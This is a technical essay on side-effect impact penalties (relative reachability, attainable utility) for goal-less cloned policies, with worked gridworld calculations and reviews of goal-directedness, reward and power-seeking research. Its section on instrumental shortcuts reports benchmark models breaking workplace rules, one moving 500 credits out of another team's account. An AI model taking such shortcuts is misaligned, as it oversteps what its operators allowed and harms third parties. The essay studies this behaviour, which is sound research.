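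Their smallest example has two states, with no way back from the second to the first. Suppose there is food on the table in the first state and somebody has eaten it in the second. The baseline policy lets the person eat, and another policy prevents it. Suppose also that a future task is equally likely to require either state, that γ is 0.9, and that β is the weight on future tasks. Excluding the first step, which is the same for both policies, the no-reward value is 0.45β for letting the person eat and 0.855β for preventing it. An agent that maximised this auxiliary reward would therefore prevent the person from eating.

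A clone does not respond to the difference between 0.45 and 0.855, so if the porter always let people eat, the clone probably will too. But anyone who used these numbers to assess clones would conclude that a clone that takes people's food away is better. Without a reward, a bad incentive becomes a measurement error, but it becomes an incentive again once somebody uses the measurements to select or reweight policies.

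The same paper has an example in which the stepwise inaction baseline produces such an error. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open incurs no further penalty and a maximiser has no incentive to close it.

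Suppose two clones leave the house and only one closes the door. Both incur the penalty for the vase, although it breaks in only one case. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the careful clone may even get the higher total, because saving the vase is another departure from the default. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline policy from the start of the episode instead. The penalty then compares each clone's outcome with a closed door and an intact vase, which separates the two clones correctly.

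### The maximiser inside the auxiliary values

The formulas for reachability and attainable utility both contain a maximum over all policies. The calculation therefore includes a maximising policy for each auxiliary objective, but the policy under assessment doesn't have to be one of them. A state has the same attainable utility whether a planner chose to go there or a behaviour-cloned policy reached it by accident.

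In the SafeLife experiment, Turner and colleagues kept the auxiliary network's estimates fixed while a separate agent trained on the penalised reward. If a clone had taken the same actions in the same states as that agent, the fixed estimates would have given it the same penalties. (They might have been less accurate if the clone had gone to places unlike those in which the auxiliary network trained.)

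This part of the calculation therefore still works without a primary reward, but it describes abilities that the clone may not have. For example, the best possible policy can walk back from the door and fetch the vase, but the clone may only be able to cross the room. Using the clone's own values instead would measure something else.

### Correction and replacement

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli formalized AUP's original justification, that designers will later correct the reward, as a game between a human and an assistant. The human knows the true reward function, and the assistant knows only how probable each candidate is. At every step, the human reveals the true function with probability $p$. After that, the assistant follows an optimal policy for it.

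They prove that, until the human reveals the true reward, the assistant does best by maximising

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average of the candidate rewards in state $s$, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the optimal value of that state under candidate $R$. The first term covers the case in which the assistant must carry on with its best guess. The second covers the case in which it learns the truth and has to start work on it from wherever it is.

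The same trade-off can take the form of a reward minus a weighted penalty. The penalty is the average loss of optimal value compared with a policy of doing nothing, and its weight is $p/(1-p)$. If the designers expect to correct the agent after ten steps on average, $p$ is 0.1 and the weight is 0.11. If they expect to correct it after two, the weight is 1. The weight in this game therefore depends on how soon the designers expect to correct the reward, not on how wrong the reward might be.

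Turner and colleagues claim only that their result looks somewhat similar to AUP, and it differs in two ways. Their penalty lets gains offset losses, whereas AUP counts both as changes. Their baseline also runs from the start of the episode instead of branching off at each step. The theorem therefore supports something close to AUP, but not AUP's exact formula.

The argument fails for a clone when someone corrects it, because the clone will go on copying the porter. Some policies trained on a reward may also fail to switch to a new one when somebody reveals it. According to a footnote in the paper, treating reward functions as goals can be misleading. The footnote cites Turner's view that rewards are better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to them during training.

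In a weaker version of the argument, designers who are unhappy with the clone replace it instead of correcting it. They switch it off, and a better program takes over the robot where it stands. The attainable utilities then measure what the successor could still achieve. Using optimal values makes sense to the extent that the successor is competent.

The score in Turner and colleagues' experiments already fits this interpretation. They let a policy act for ten steps, summed its reward, and added the discounted optimal value of its final state. They averaged the result over a set of reward functions that the policy had never observed, in one case 1,000 random functions. A different policy could take over after the ten steps, but the score is calculated as if that policy would start with the robot's body and position. A person who came to tidy the room, by contrast, would care about the vase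 but probably not about which tile the robot had stopped on.

### A score for a fixed policy

The penalty term needs no primary reward, so one can add up the penalties that a policy incurs without subtracting them from anything:

$$I_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})\right]$$

The *policy impact score* is the expected discounted sum of impact penalties when policy π starts in state $s_0$ and never changes. The name is not standard, but the quantity closely resembles the no-reward value. If the auxiliary reward is minus the impact penalty, the no-reward value is minus the policy impact score, except that the two start counting at different times. Krakovna and colleagues used the no-reward value to test whether a maximiser would have a reason to interfere, but their definition covers any policy, and they calculate the value for two fixed policies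 in the example with no way back.

λ does not appear in the formula. It would multiply every policy's score by the same number and could not change which of two policies had the higher one.

### A worked example with three states

The complete calculation uses a version of the room with three states. In A, the robot is at the start and the vase is whole. In B, it is at the goal and the vase is whole. In C, it is at the goal and the vase is broken. The robot can step from A to B or C, and from B back to A, but it cannot leave C. It can also stay in any state. All discount factors are 0.9.

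Each of the three states has an auxiliary reward function that gives 1 for every step the robot spends in that state, including the current step. A robot already in the state can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 by staying there. A robot one step away can collect 9, and a robot two steps away can collect 8.1. Reachability in these three cases is 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

| Target state | Reachability from A | Reachability from B | Reachability from C | Attainable total from A | Attainable total from B | Attainable total from C |
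|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |

The robot starts in A. If it did nothing, it would stay in A, so A is the baseline for its first step. Inaction rollouts would give the same results because nothing in this room changes by itself.

Relative reachability averages the losses and ignores the gains. If the robot moves to B, A becomes harder to reach by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and C becomes harder to reach by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. B itself becomes easier to reach, which counts as zero:

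$$d_{RR}(B; A) = \frac{0.1 + 0 + 0.09}{3} = 0.063$$

If it moves to C, it can no longer reach A or B at all:

$$d_{RR}(C; A) = \frac{1 + 0.9 + 0}{3} = 0.633$$

For AUP, every change counts. Moving to B changes the three attainable totals by 1, 1 and 0.9, which makes 2.9. Moving to C changes them by 10, 9 and 1, which makes 20. The totals available from the baseline add up to 10 + 9 + 9 = 28. The scaled penalties are therefore

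$$\frac{2.9}{28} = 0.104 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20}{28} = 0.714$$

These figures come from comparing the values of the states the robot arrives in, as Krakovna and colleagues do when they define attainable utility. The original AUP formula compares the values of actions taken in A, so every difference appears one step later. It gives 2.61/26.2 = 0.100 for B and 18/26.2 = 0.687 for C. The choice makes little difference here, but anyone comparing published scores would need to know which version was used.

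Now suppose that a clone of the porter is in A. It goes to B nine times in ten and to C one time in ten. Its expected penalties for the first step are

$$0.9 \times 0.063 + 0.1 \times 0.633 = 0.120$$

for relative reachability, and

$$0.9 \times 0.104 + 0.1 \times 0.714 = 0.165$$

for AUP. If the clone stays wherever it arrives, it does the same as the no-op from then on and incurs no further penalties. In that case, 0.120 and 0.165 are also its complete policy impact scores.

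The calculation used a map of the room, a discount factor, three target states, a no-op and the probabilities of the clone's actions, but it did not use any goal of the clone's. A planner with a peculiar reward function, or a machine that picked actions at random, would get the same scores if it took the same actions with the same probabilities.

One possible interpretation involves a successor program that takes over after the first step and whose task is equally likely to be any of the three auxiliary rewards. Its expected total would be 9.33 if the robot were still in A, but it is 8.46 after the clone's first step, which is 9% less. This drop is well below AUP's 0.165 because the successor's gains offset some of its losses, whereas AUP counts gains as further changes.

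The score becomes harder to interpret over longer periods. Consider a second clone, which walks back and forth between A and B for ever and never touches the vase. Each trip to B incurs an AUP penalty of 0.104. Each trip back incurs 2.9/27.1 = 0.107, because the baseline is now B. The discounted sum is

$$\frac{0.104 + 0.9 \times 0.107}{1 - 0.81} = 1.05$$

A policy that walks straight into the vase and then stops scores only 0.714, so by this measure the careful walker has the greater impact. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes each trip add less to the score, but it also gives more weight to later trips. The careful walker still scores higher, at about 1.0 compared with 0.67.

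Under relative reachability the order is correct, but the careful walker still scores 0.491, about four times as much as the first clone, which breaks the vase one time in ten. Setting the reachability discount to 1 removes the penalty for walking, so the careful walker scores 0 and the first clone 0.067. All of these scores follow from their definitions, and the clones behave the same way throughout. The choice of discount depends on whether the person measuring wants to count delays or only permanent losses, which can't be determined from either clone's policy.

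## Checking whether the policy has a goal

So far we have treated the porter's clone as a policy without a goal because its training used no reward. But a good copy of a purposeful person may behave just as they do. If the clone behaves as though it had a goal, the warnings about interference and offsetting, which assume a policy that seeks a higher score, might apply to it.

### A reward that fits every policy

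It is easy to find an objective for any policy. Take a robot that always walks into the vase, and define a reward of 1 for every action it takes and 0 for every other action. The robot is now optimal. The same trick works for a robot that turns in circles. For a clone that goes round the vase nine times in ten and breaks it otherwise, the reward has to pay equally for both actions, and then every other mixture of the two is just as good. (A reward that is always zero makes every policy whatsoever optimal.)

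Such a reward can't be used to predict what the policy does, because one has to know that before writing the reward down. It also can't replace the missing first term of $r - \lambda d$, because its scale is arbitrary. Suppose an episode in the three-state room lasts one step and the robot always walks into the vase. The invented reward for this is 1 and the relative reachability penalty is 0.633, so a maximiser would stop walking into the vase once λ exceeded about 1.6. An invented reward of 10 fits the robot's behaviour equally well, but raises the threshold to about 16.

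### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to say that a system has goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of what a policy will do, one based on the assumption that it pursues a utility function $U$ and the other on the assumption that it picks actions at random.

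The first prediction has to allow for incompetence, since an agent can pursue a goal badly. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies form a set $\Pi_U$, and MEG uses whichever of them predicts the observed policy π best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

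Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions. When there is only one decision, each policy in $\Pi_U$ gives an action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility. A β of zero means choosing at random, a very large β means always taking the best action, and a negative β means favouring worse actions.

In the worked example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting policy in the set also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, with β = log 2. The log probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is −0.50 on average, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

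A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero for every utility function, because no hypothesis about goals can predict it better than chance. Any policy also scores zero for a utility function that its actions can't affect.

The three-state room shows how much the score depends on the choice of utility function. If we treat the robot's first step from A as its only decision, it has three options: A (stay), B (goal, vase whole) and C (goal, vase broken). The maximum score is then log 3, or 1.10.

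| Policy | Utility 1 if the vase is whole | Utility 1 for being in B | Any utility function of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone: B nine times in ten, otherwise C | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Always B | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always C | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The clone looks weakly goal-directed if we hypothesize that it aims to protect the vase, but strongly goal-directed if we hypothesize that it aims to be at the goal with the vase intact. An observer who considered only the vase would have missed most of the pattern in its behavior.

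The trivial reward is possible again in the last column. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving the policy's own actions out of the utility function, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. But in this room the next state reveals the action, so an unrestricted function of the state can still reward exactly what the robot did. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

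The table also shows that the measure gives equal credit for maximising and minimising. The robot that always breaks the vase scores 1.10 for the utility function that rewards keeping it whole. The robot that never breaks it scores only 0.41, because it had two ways of sparing the vase and the hypothesis doesn't determine which it would take. MacDermott and colleagues reasonably hold that a policy doesn't reliably do badly by accident, but they also offer a signed version, which is better for investigating side effects because it gives negative scores to policies that do worse than random.

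In CliffWorld, a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge, an optimal policy's MEG score fell towards zero as it was made to act at random more often. Goal-directedness towards the stated reward also fell when the goal was widened from one square to as many as four, even though the policy measured was optimal for each version, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming at it. A search over many utility functions still gave high scores, since each policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it were aiming for those in particular.

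The measure has two limits for clones. Computing it requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of the robot isn't enough. The score also depends only on behaviour in the situations the policy meets, so a clone that copies the porter perfectly in those situations gets the same score. If a wheelchair is then put in the way, the porter may find another route while the clone stands still. A high score in the familiar room is therefore poor evidence of how the clone would react to an unfamiliar penalty.

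### Reward in training and goals afterwards

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not pursue the reward it was trained on. After developing AUP, Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a policy during training and need not become what the policy pursues. He has since put a warning on some of his earlier writing about AUP, where he had treated reward functions as if they specified goals.

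His argument rests on how training works. In a policy-gradient method such as PPO, used to train the SafeLife agents, the network tries actions and the reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces them. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, nothing in its training has made it want to press the button. It might even have a reason not to, if doing so would turn it into a robot that no longer cleared up rubbish.

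The essay defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without the task being done to having the task done without getting reward. Turner expected that training would usually not produce one. He argued that selecting policies for high reward doesn't settle whether they become reward optimizers, because training selects equally for everything that went along with the reward. He also argued that evolution selected for genetic fitness without making people care chiefly about their own.

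If he is right, the SafeLife agent trained with AUP may have learned to go round green patterns without ever aiming for a low penalty. Much like the clone, it would then lack the objective that the incentive analysis assumes. We could not predict its behaviour in a new environment by working out what would maximise the penalised reward there.

The main objection is that the essay covers too few algorithms. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* credits the writer Gwern with the view that reward is the target for a broad range of them. The clearest cases are agents that plan, because a program that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward is optimising reward as it acts. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, but that may not be enough, because a network trained by such a method could in principle learn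 to plan towards reward. Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about it. Turner now accepts that he overlooked this.

The objection succeeds for several agents in the AUP gridworlds, which planned with a perfect model. It is an open question whether it succeeds for the SafeLife agents. Even if Turner is right about them, part of the incentive analysis still applies, because it can describe what training will reinforce. In the Sushi gridworld, some agents learned to take the dish off the belt because that had led to a higher penalised reward. They could learn this without caring about reward, but they had to try the action during training, so an incentive may have no effect if the agent never tries the rewarded action in training.

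### What language models do with a goal in the prompt

A language-model policy normally has a stated task, so one can ask how hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG tend to confuse trying with ability. (Everitt is also an author of the MEG paper.) Their own measure compares a model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

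$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

The experimenters estimated the model's abilities from separate subtasks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. The experimenters first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. If random stacking gave a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm and the model built one of 17 cm, its score would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

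The experiment tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, with 30 runs for each of three numbers of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the models. However, all eight date from early 2025 or before, and the test covers only the goal in the prompt. A model with a trained preference for short answers would score low even if it pursued that preference fully.

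In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated goals in a setting close to the impact-penalty gridworlds. They asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When there were two equally short routes with a key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time.

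A designer would call picking up the useless key a side effect, but it may not be explained by any goal. The model may have acquired a weak preference for keys, or it may have learned that stories and games with keys usually need them. Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves, and its actions were mostly consistent with both. This is evidence that the model plans towards the goal square, but it doesn't settle whether a goal explains picking up the key.

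### Preferences that no prompt asked for

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had put in a prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeated each comparison with the order swapped. They then fitted a utility to each event so that a larger difference in utility meant the model chose the higher-utility event more reliably.

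Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of events formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first event to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. When the experimenters asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

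The experimenters also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They built 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states that led to two final states with different probabilities. If a model cares about the final states, its utilities for the starting states should follow from those probabilities, as they would in a value function. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. When the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities, the utilities no longer fit a value function. This rules out the possibility that a value function would have fit any set of numbers. It may also mean that the models relied on familiar associations between events instead of calculating with the probabilities they were given.

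The most disputed part is the forced choice between "A" and "B". Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reproduced a ranking of countries with forced choices, but when it added a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

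Developers train models to avoid stating opinions, so a neutral answer may be a trained evasion, and *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choices as a way around this. But a forced choice also produces a ranking from an indifferent model if some small bias tips it the same way each time. Neither format lets us distinguish a hidden preference from a habit of answering. Answers to numerical questions are less orderly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Those judgments were about somebody else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the models have their own.

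For an impact penalty, it matters more whether such preferences affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

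Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could tell good work from bad, since entries won 77% of the time when the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, with a clear effect in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, but they did not simply ignore it. When a win would fund something plainly harmful, they wrote worse entries, which won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Coherent choices are therefore weak evidence that a model will work towards what it chose, at least when the work is writing.

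### Shortcuts that are useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how ten models acted in a simulated workplace. Each model did seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team. Each task had eight versions that changed one condition at a time, and the shortcut broke the rules in most of them. Each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

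Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the experimenters blocked the approved procedure, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. With that procedure blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Describing the task as critical made no difference.

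One pair of versions comes close to testing what the incentive analysis assumes. The rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, but it helped with the task in only one. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and 0.5% when it didn't. They were responding to whether an action was useful, which a policy of fixed habits would not do unless its training happened to cover the difference. The numbers are small (17 runs against 1), and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their benchmark records behaviour, not the goals behind it. The shortcut was also useful for the assigned task, so the result doesn't support the idea that the models had aims of their own.

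### Using the answer with an impact penalty

If a policy does respond to what is useful, we can predict its behaviour from the known faults of each baseline. Someone who puts an impact penalty in such a model's prompt, or trains the model on one, should expect it to find the equivalent of taking the sushi off the belt. The most direct check is to introduce the penalty in a harmless setting and see whether the behaviour changes, because neither a high MEG score nor a coherent set of preferences establishes that it will. For language models, Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a plain instruction may work better than attaching consequences to success.

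A positive finding doesn't determine λ, because MEG is the same for a utility function and for ten times that function. The clone's behaviour on its first step fits a utility of 1 for being in B with β = 2.9 and a utility of 10 with β = 0.29 equally well. If we subtract the same penalty from both utilities and keep each β, the second model predicts a tenth of the effect.

A finding that the policy has no goal depends on which goals the investigator tested. If the finding is correct, investigators need not worry that the policy will exploit the baseline, though the baseline can still give misleading measurements. The policy may also still be harmful. For example, the random policy in the three-state room has no goal-directedness for any utility function, yet it breaks the vase on its first step one time in three. Its expected relative reachability penalty for that step is 0.232, about twice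 the clone's 0.120.

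## Choosing whose abilities are measured

Both penalties measure what somebody could still achieve after an action. In the formulas so far, this is a perfect planner that takes over the robot's body where it stands, but the mathematics works equally well with anyone else's abilities. One could calculate what the clone itself will achieve, what a language model would achieve with a different prompt, or what people will be able to do in the room afterwards.

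The choice of whose abilities to measure can completely change the result for a clone. For example, a clone that always breaks the vase in the three-state room steps from A (start, vase whole) to C (goal, vase broken) and stays there.

### A perfect planner in the robot's place

As in the earlier calculation, the clone's step changes a perfect planner's three attainable totals by 10, 9 and 1, or 20 in all. A competent successor would lose or gain these amounts by inheriting the robot in C instead of A.

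The *future-task method*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the no-reward value, makes this successor explicit. They assume that the agent will receive a second, random task and start on it from wherever the current task ends. Each possible task $i$ is to reach one particular state and has probability $F(i)$. While working on its current task, the agent receives an extra reward for being in a good position to do the next one:

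$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V^*_i(s), \qquad V^*_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy takes to complete task $i$ from state $s$, and β is the weight on future tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the agent switches to the next task at that step.

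By itself, this reward creates the interference incentive in the earlier food example. The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start and is now in state $s'$. Both agents set off for the same goal, and the real one earns its reward only when both have arrived:

$$V^*_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, no policy can then have a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy.

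In the three-state room, suppose the baseline policy stays in A. After the clone breaks the vase, the filtered values for the three goals are 0, 0 and 0.9, which average 0.3. If the robot had stayed in A, the values would have averaged 0.933. The difference, 0.633, equals the relative reachability penalty for that step. The two methods create the same incentives whenever the environment is deterministic and they use the same baseline.

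The experiments included a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collects coins and can push boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them. With two boxes, an agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state misplaced both, because collecting a coin was already irreversible and misplacing the boxes lost it no further reward. The future-task agent misplaced neither. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation misplaced about one box every two episodes with two boxes, and about one per episode with three. Working out what a perfect planner could do therefore takes a lot of computation even in a small puzzle.

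A perfect planner may also be too capable. Suppose the room contains a tube of glue, and an ideal sequence of five moves would mend the vase and return the robot to A. Starting from C, the planner could then collect 5.9 for A and 5.3 for B, and the summed change would fall from 20 to 8.8. If no actual robot or person could mend the vase that way, 8.8 would understate the damage.

But measuring the planner's abilities has an important advantage for a policy without a goal. Those abilities don't depend on the clone's habits, so the clone can't get a lower score by being incompetent or destructive.

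### The clone as it is

The clone's own values take less computation to estimate, because this only requires running the clone and adding up the reward it collects. Starting from A, the vase-breaking clone collects 1 on the reward for A, for the single step it spends there. It collects nothing for B, which it never visits, and 9 for C, which it reaches one step later. Starting from C, it collects nothing for A or B and 10 for C. The changes are 1, 0 and 1, so breaking the vase now counts as 2 instead of 20.

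The clone has lost access to A and B, but its own values fall very little because it was never going to stay in A or visit B. This defeats the purpose of the measure, since the habit that causes the harm also leads the measure to understate it.

Suppose clones differ in their probability $q$ of stepping to C rather than B, and each stays wherever it arrives. If we measure with a clone's own values, the expected change on its first step is 2 + 36q(1 − q).

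| Chance of breaking the vase | Expected change, perfect planner's values | Expected change, clone's own values |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 2 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 11 |
| 100% | 20 | 2 |

A clone that always breaks the vase gets the same score as one that never does. A clone that decides by coin toss scores highest, because its first step resolves the most uncertainty about what it will do later. On-policy values therefore measure how unpredictable the clone is and indicate very little about the damage.

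The same thing happens outside this room. Suppose that a policy always takes the same action in a given state, that the action always leads to the same next state $s'$, and that doing nothing would leave the state $s$ unchanged. For any auxiliary reward $R$ between 0 and 1,

$$V_\pi(s') - V_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)V_\pi(s') - R(s)$$

Both terms on the right are between 0 and 1, so the change for each auxiliary reward can't exceed 1. Doing nothing for a step only delays what the policy will do anyway. The same limit would apply to a harmful policy, such as that of a robot that reliably burned the building down.

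On-policy values still predict what will happen if the clone stays in charge, which is useful if somebody has chosen rewards that matter, such as a reward for every step on which the vase is whole. A large change in these values may also indicate that the clone has departed from its habits, but it doesn't indicate whether those habits were good. For the clone that breaks the vase one time in ten, stepping to B changes its own values by 3.8 and stepping to C by 18.2.

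### The same model with a different prompt

A language model doesn't need to be a perfect planner to have options, because people can give it another prompt. The attainable utility for a reward could then be how much of that reward the model would collect if someone asked it to pursue it.

Suppose a language model controls the robot and follows instructions but wastes half its steps. If we ask it to stay in A, it collects 10. If we ask for B or C, delays reduce its total from 9 to about 8.2. After the robot breaks the vase, the model collects 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C. The summed change is still 20, but it matches the perfect planner's exactly only because we count the gain for C. If we count only losses, the sum is 18.2 for the clumsy model, 19 for the perfect planner and 1 for the vase-breaking clone. In this room, the measure depends much more on whether the model can follow a new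 instruction than on whether it can do so perfectly.

This choice also restores AUP's original justification, because a prompted model can respond to a correction. The calculation for the correction game still works if we replace the optimal policy with what the assistant would do after each correction.

#### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and others proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later proved a related theorem that assumes redirectability instead of optimality.

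Its simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a decision-maker assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple, and therefore chooses death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers to the outcomes, two lead to death and four to survival.

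In general, a decision-maker has some adjustable setting θ, and $f(A \mid \theta)$ is the probability that it chooses an outcome from the set $A$. It is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if every setting that favours $A$ has $n$ rearranged versions that favour $B$, and all of these versions are distinct. It follows by counting that

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : f(A\mid\theta') > f(B\mid\theta')\}$$

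where θ′ ranges over all rearrangements of a given setting. The setting need not be a utility function. One of Turner and Tadepalli's decision-makers takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. It is retargetable, although it has no preferences at all.

They also describe a "stubborn" decision-maker that chooses death whatever its setting. It isn't retargetable, and neither is the vase-breaking clone, which goes to C whatever its prompt. Measuring the clone under different prompts would therefore give 2 again.

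#### Applying this to prompts

In the paper, retargetability is a property of the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. A prompted model has already been trained, and the prompt takes the place of the reward function. The counting argument still applies as long as changing the prompt can change the goal, for instance by putting different objects into "bring me the …". The argument could also apply to cloning. A developer could retrain the clone on a porter who stays in A, so the cloning process may be retargetable even though the finished clone isn't. This only helps if someone has the time and recordings needed for retraining.

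The formal definition of retargetability is too weak for an impact measure. A decision-maker that picks an outcome at random in Pac-Man's world counts as retargetable, because no setting makes it favour death over survival. But it ignores its setting, so nobody could use it to pursue a chosen goal. Measuring options through prompts requires a model that behaves differently when asked for different things.

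What people can redirect also matters. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five possible first moves. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down. If people can redirect a decision-maker only between moves, most settings lead it to choose one of the other four, and the player dies. If people can redirect it between later outcomes, most settings lead it to climb down, since most outcomes require the player to be alive. Similarly, a shopping agent that clicks whichever button the user names is less redirectable, in the relevant sense, than one that can find either a kettle or a toaster on request.

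Measuring a policy's own abilities requires the policy to have some competence. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, was too poor at exploring to leave the first room of the game, so no reward for things in other rooms could redirect it there. Similarly, if a weak language model can't complete a task under any prompt, breaking the equipment for that task doesn't reduce what the model can achieve.

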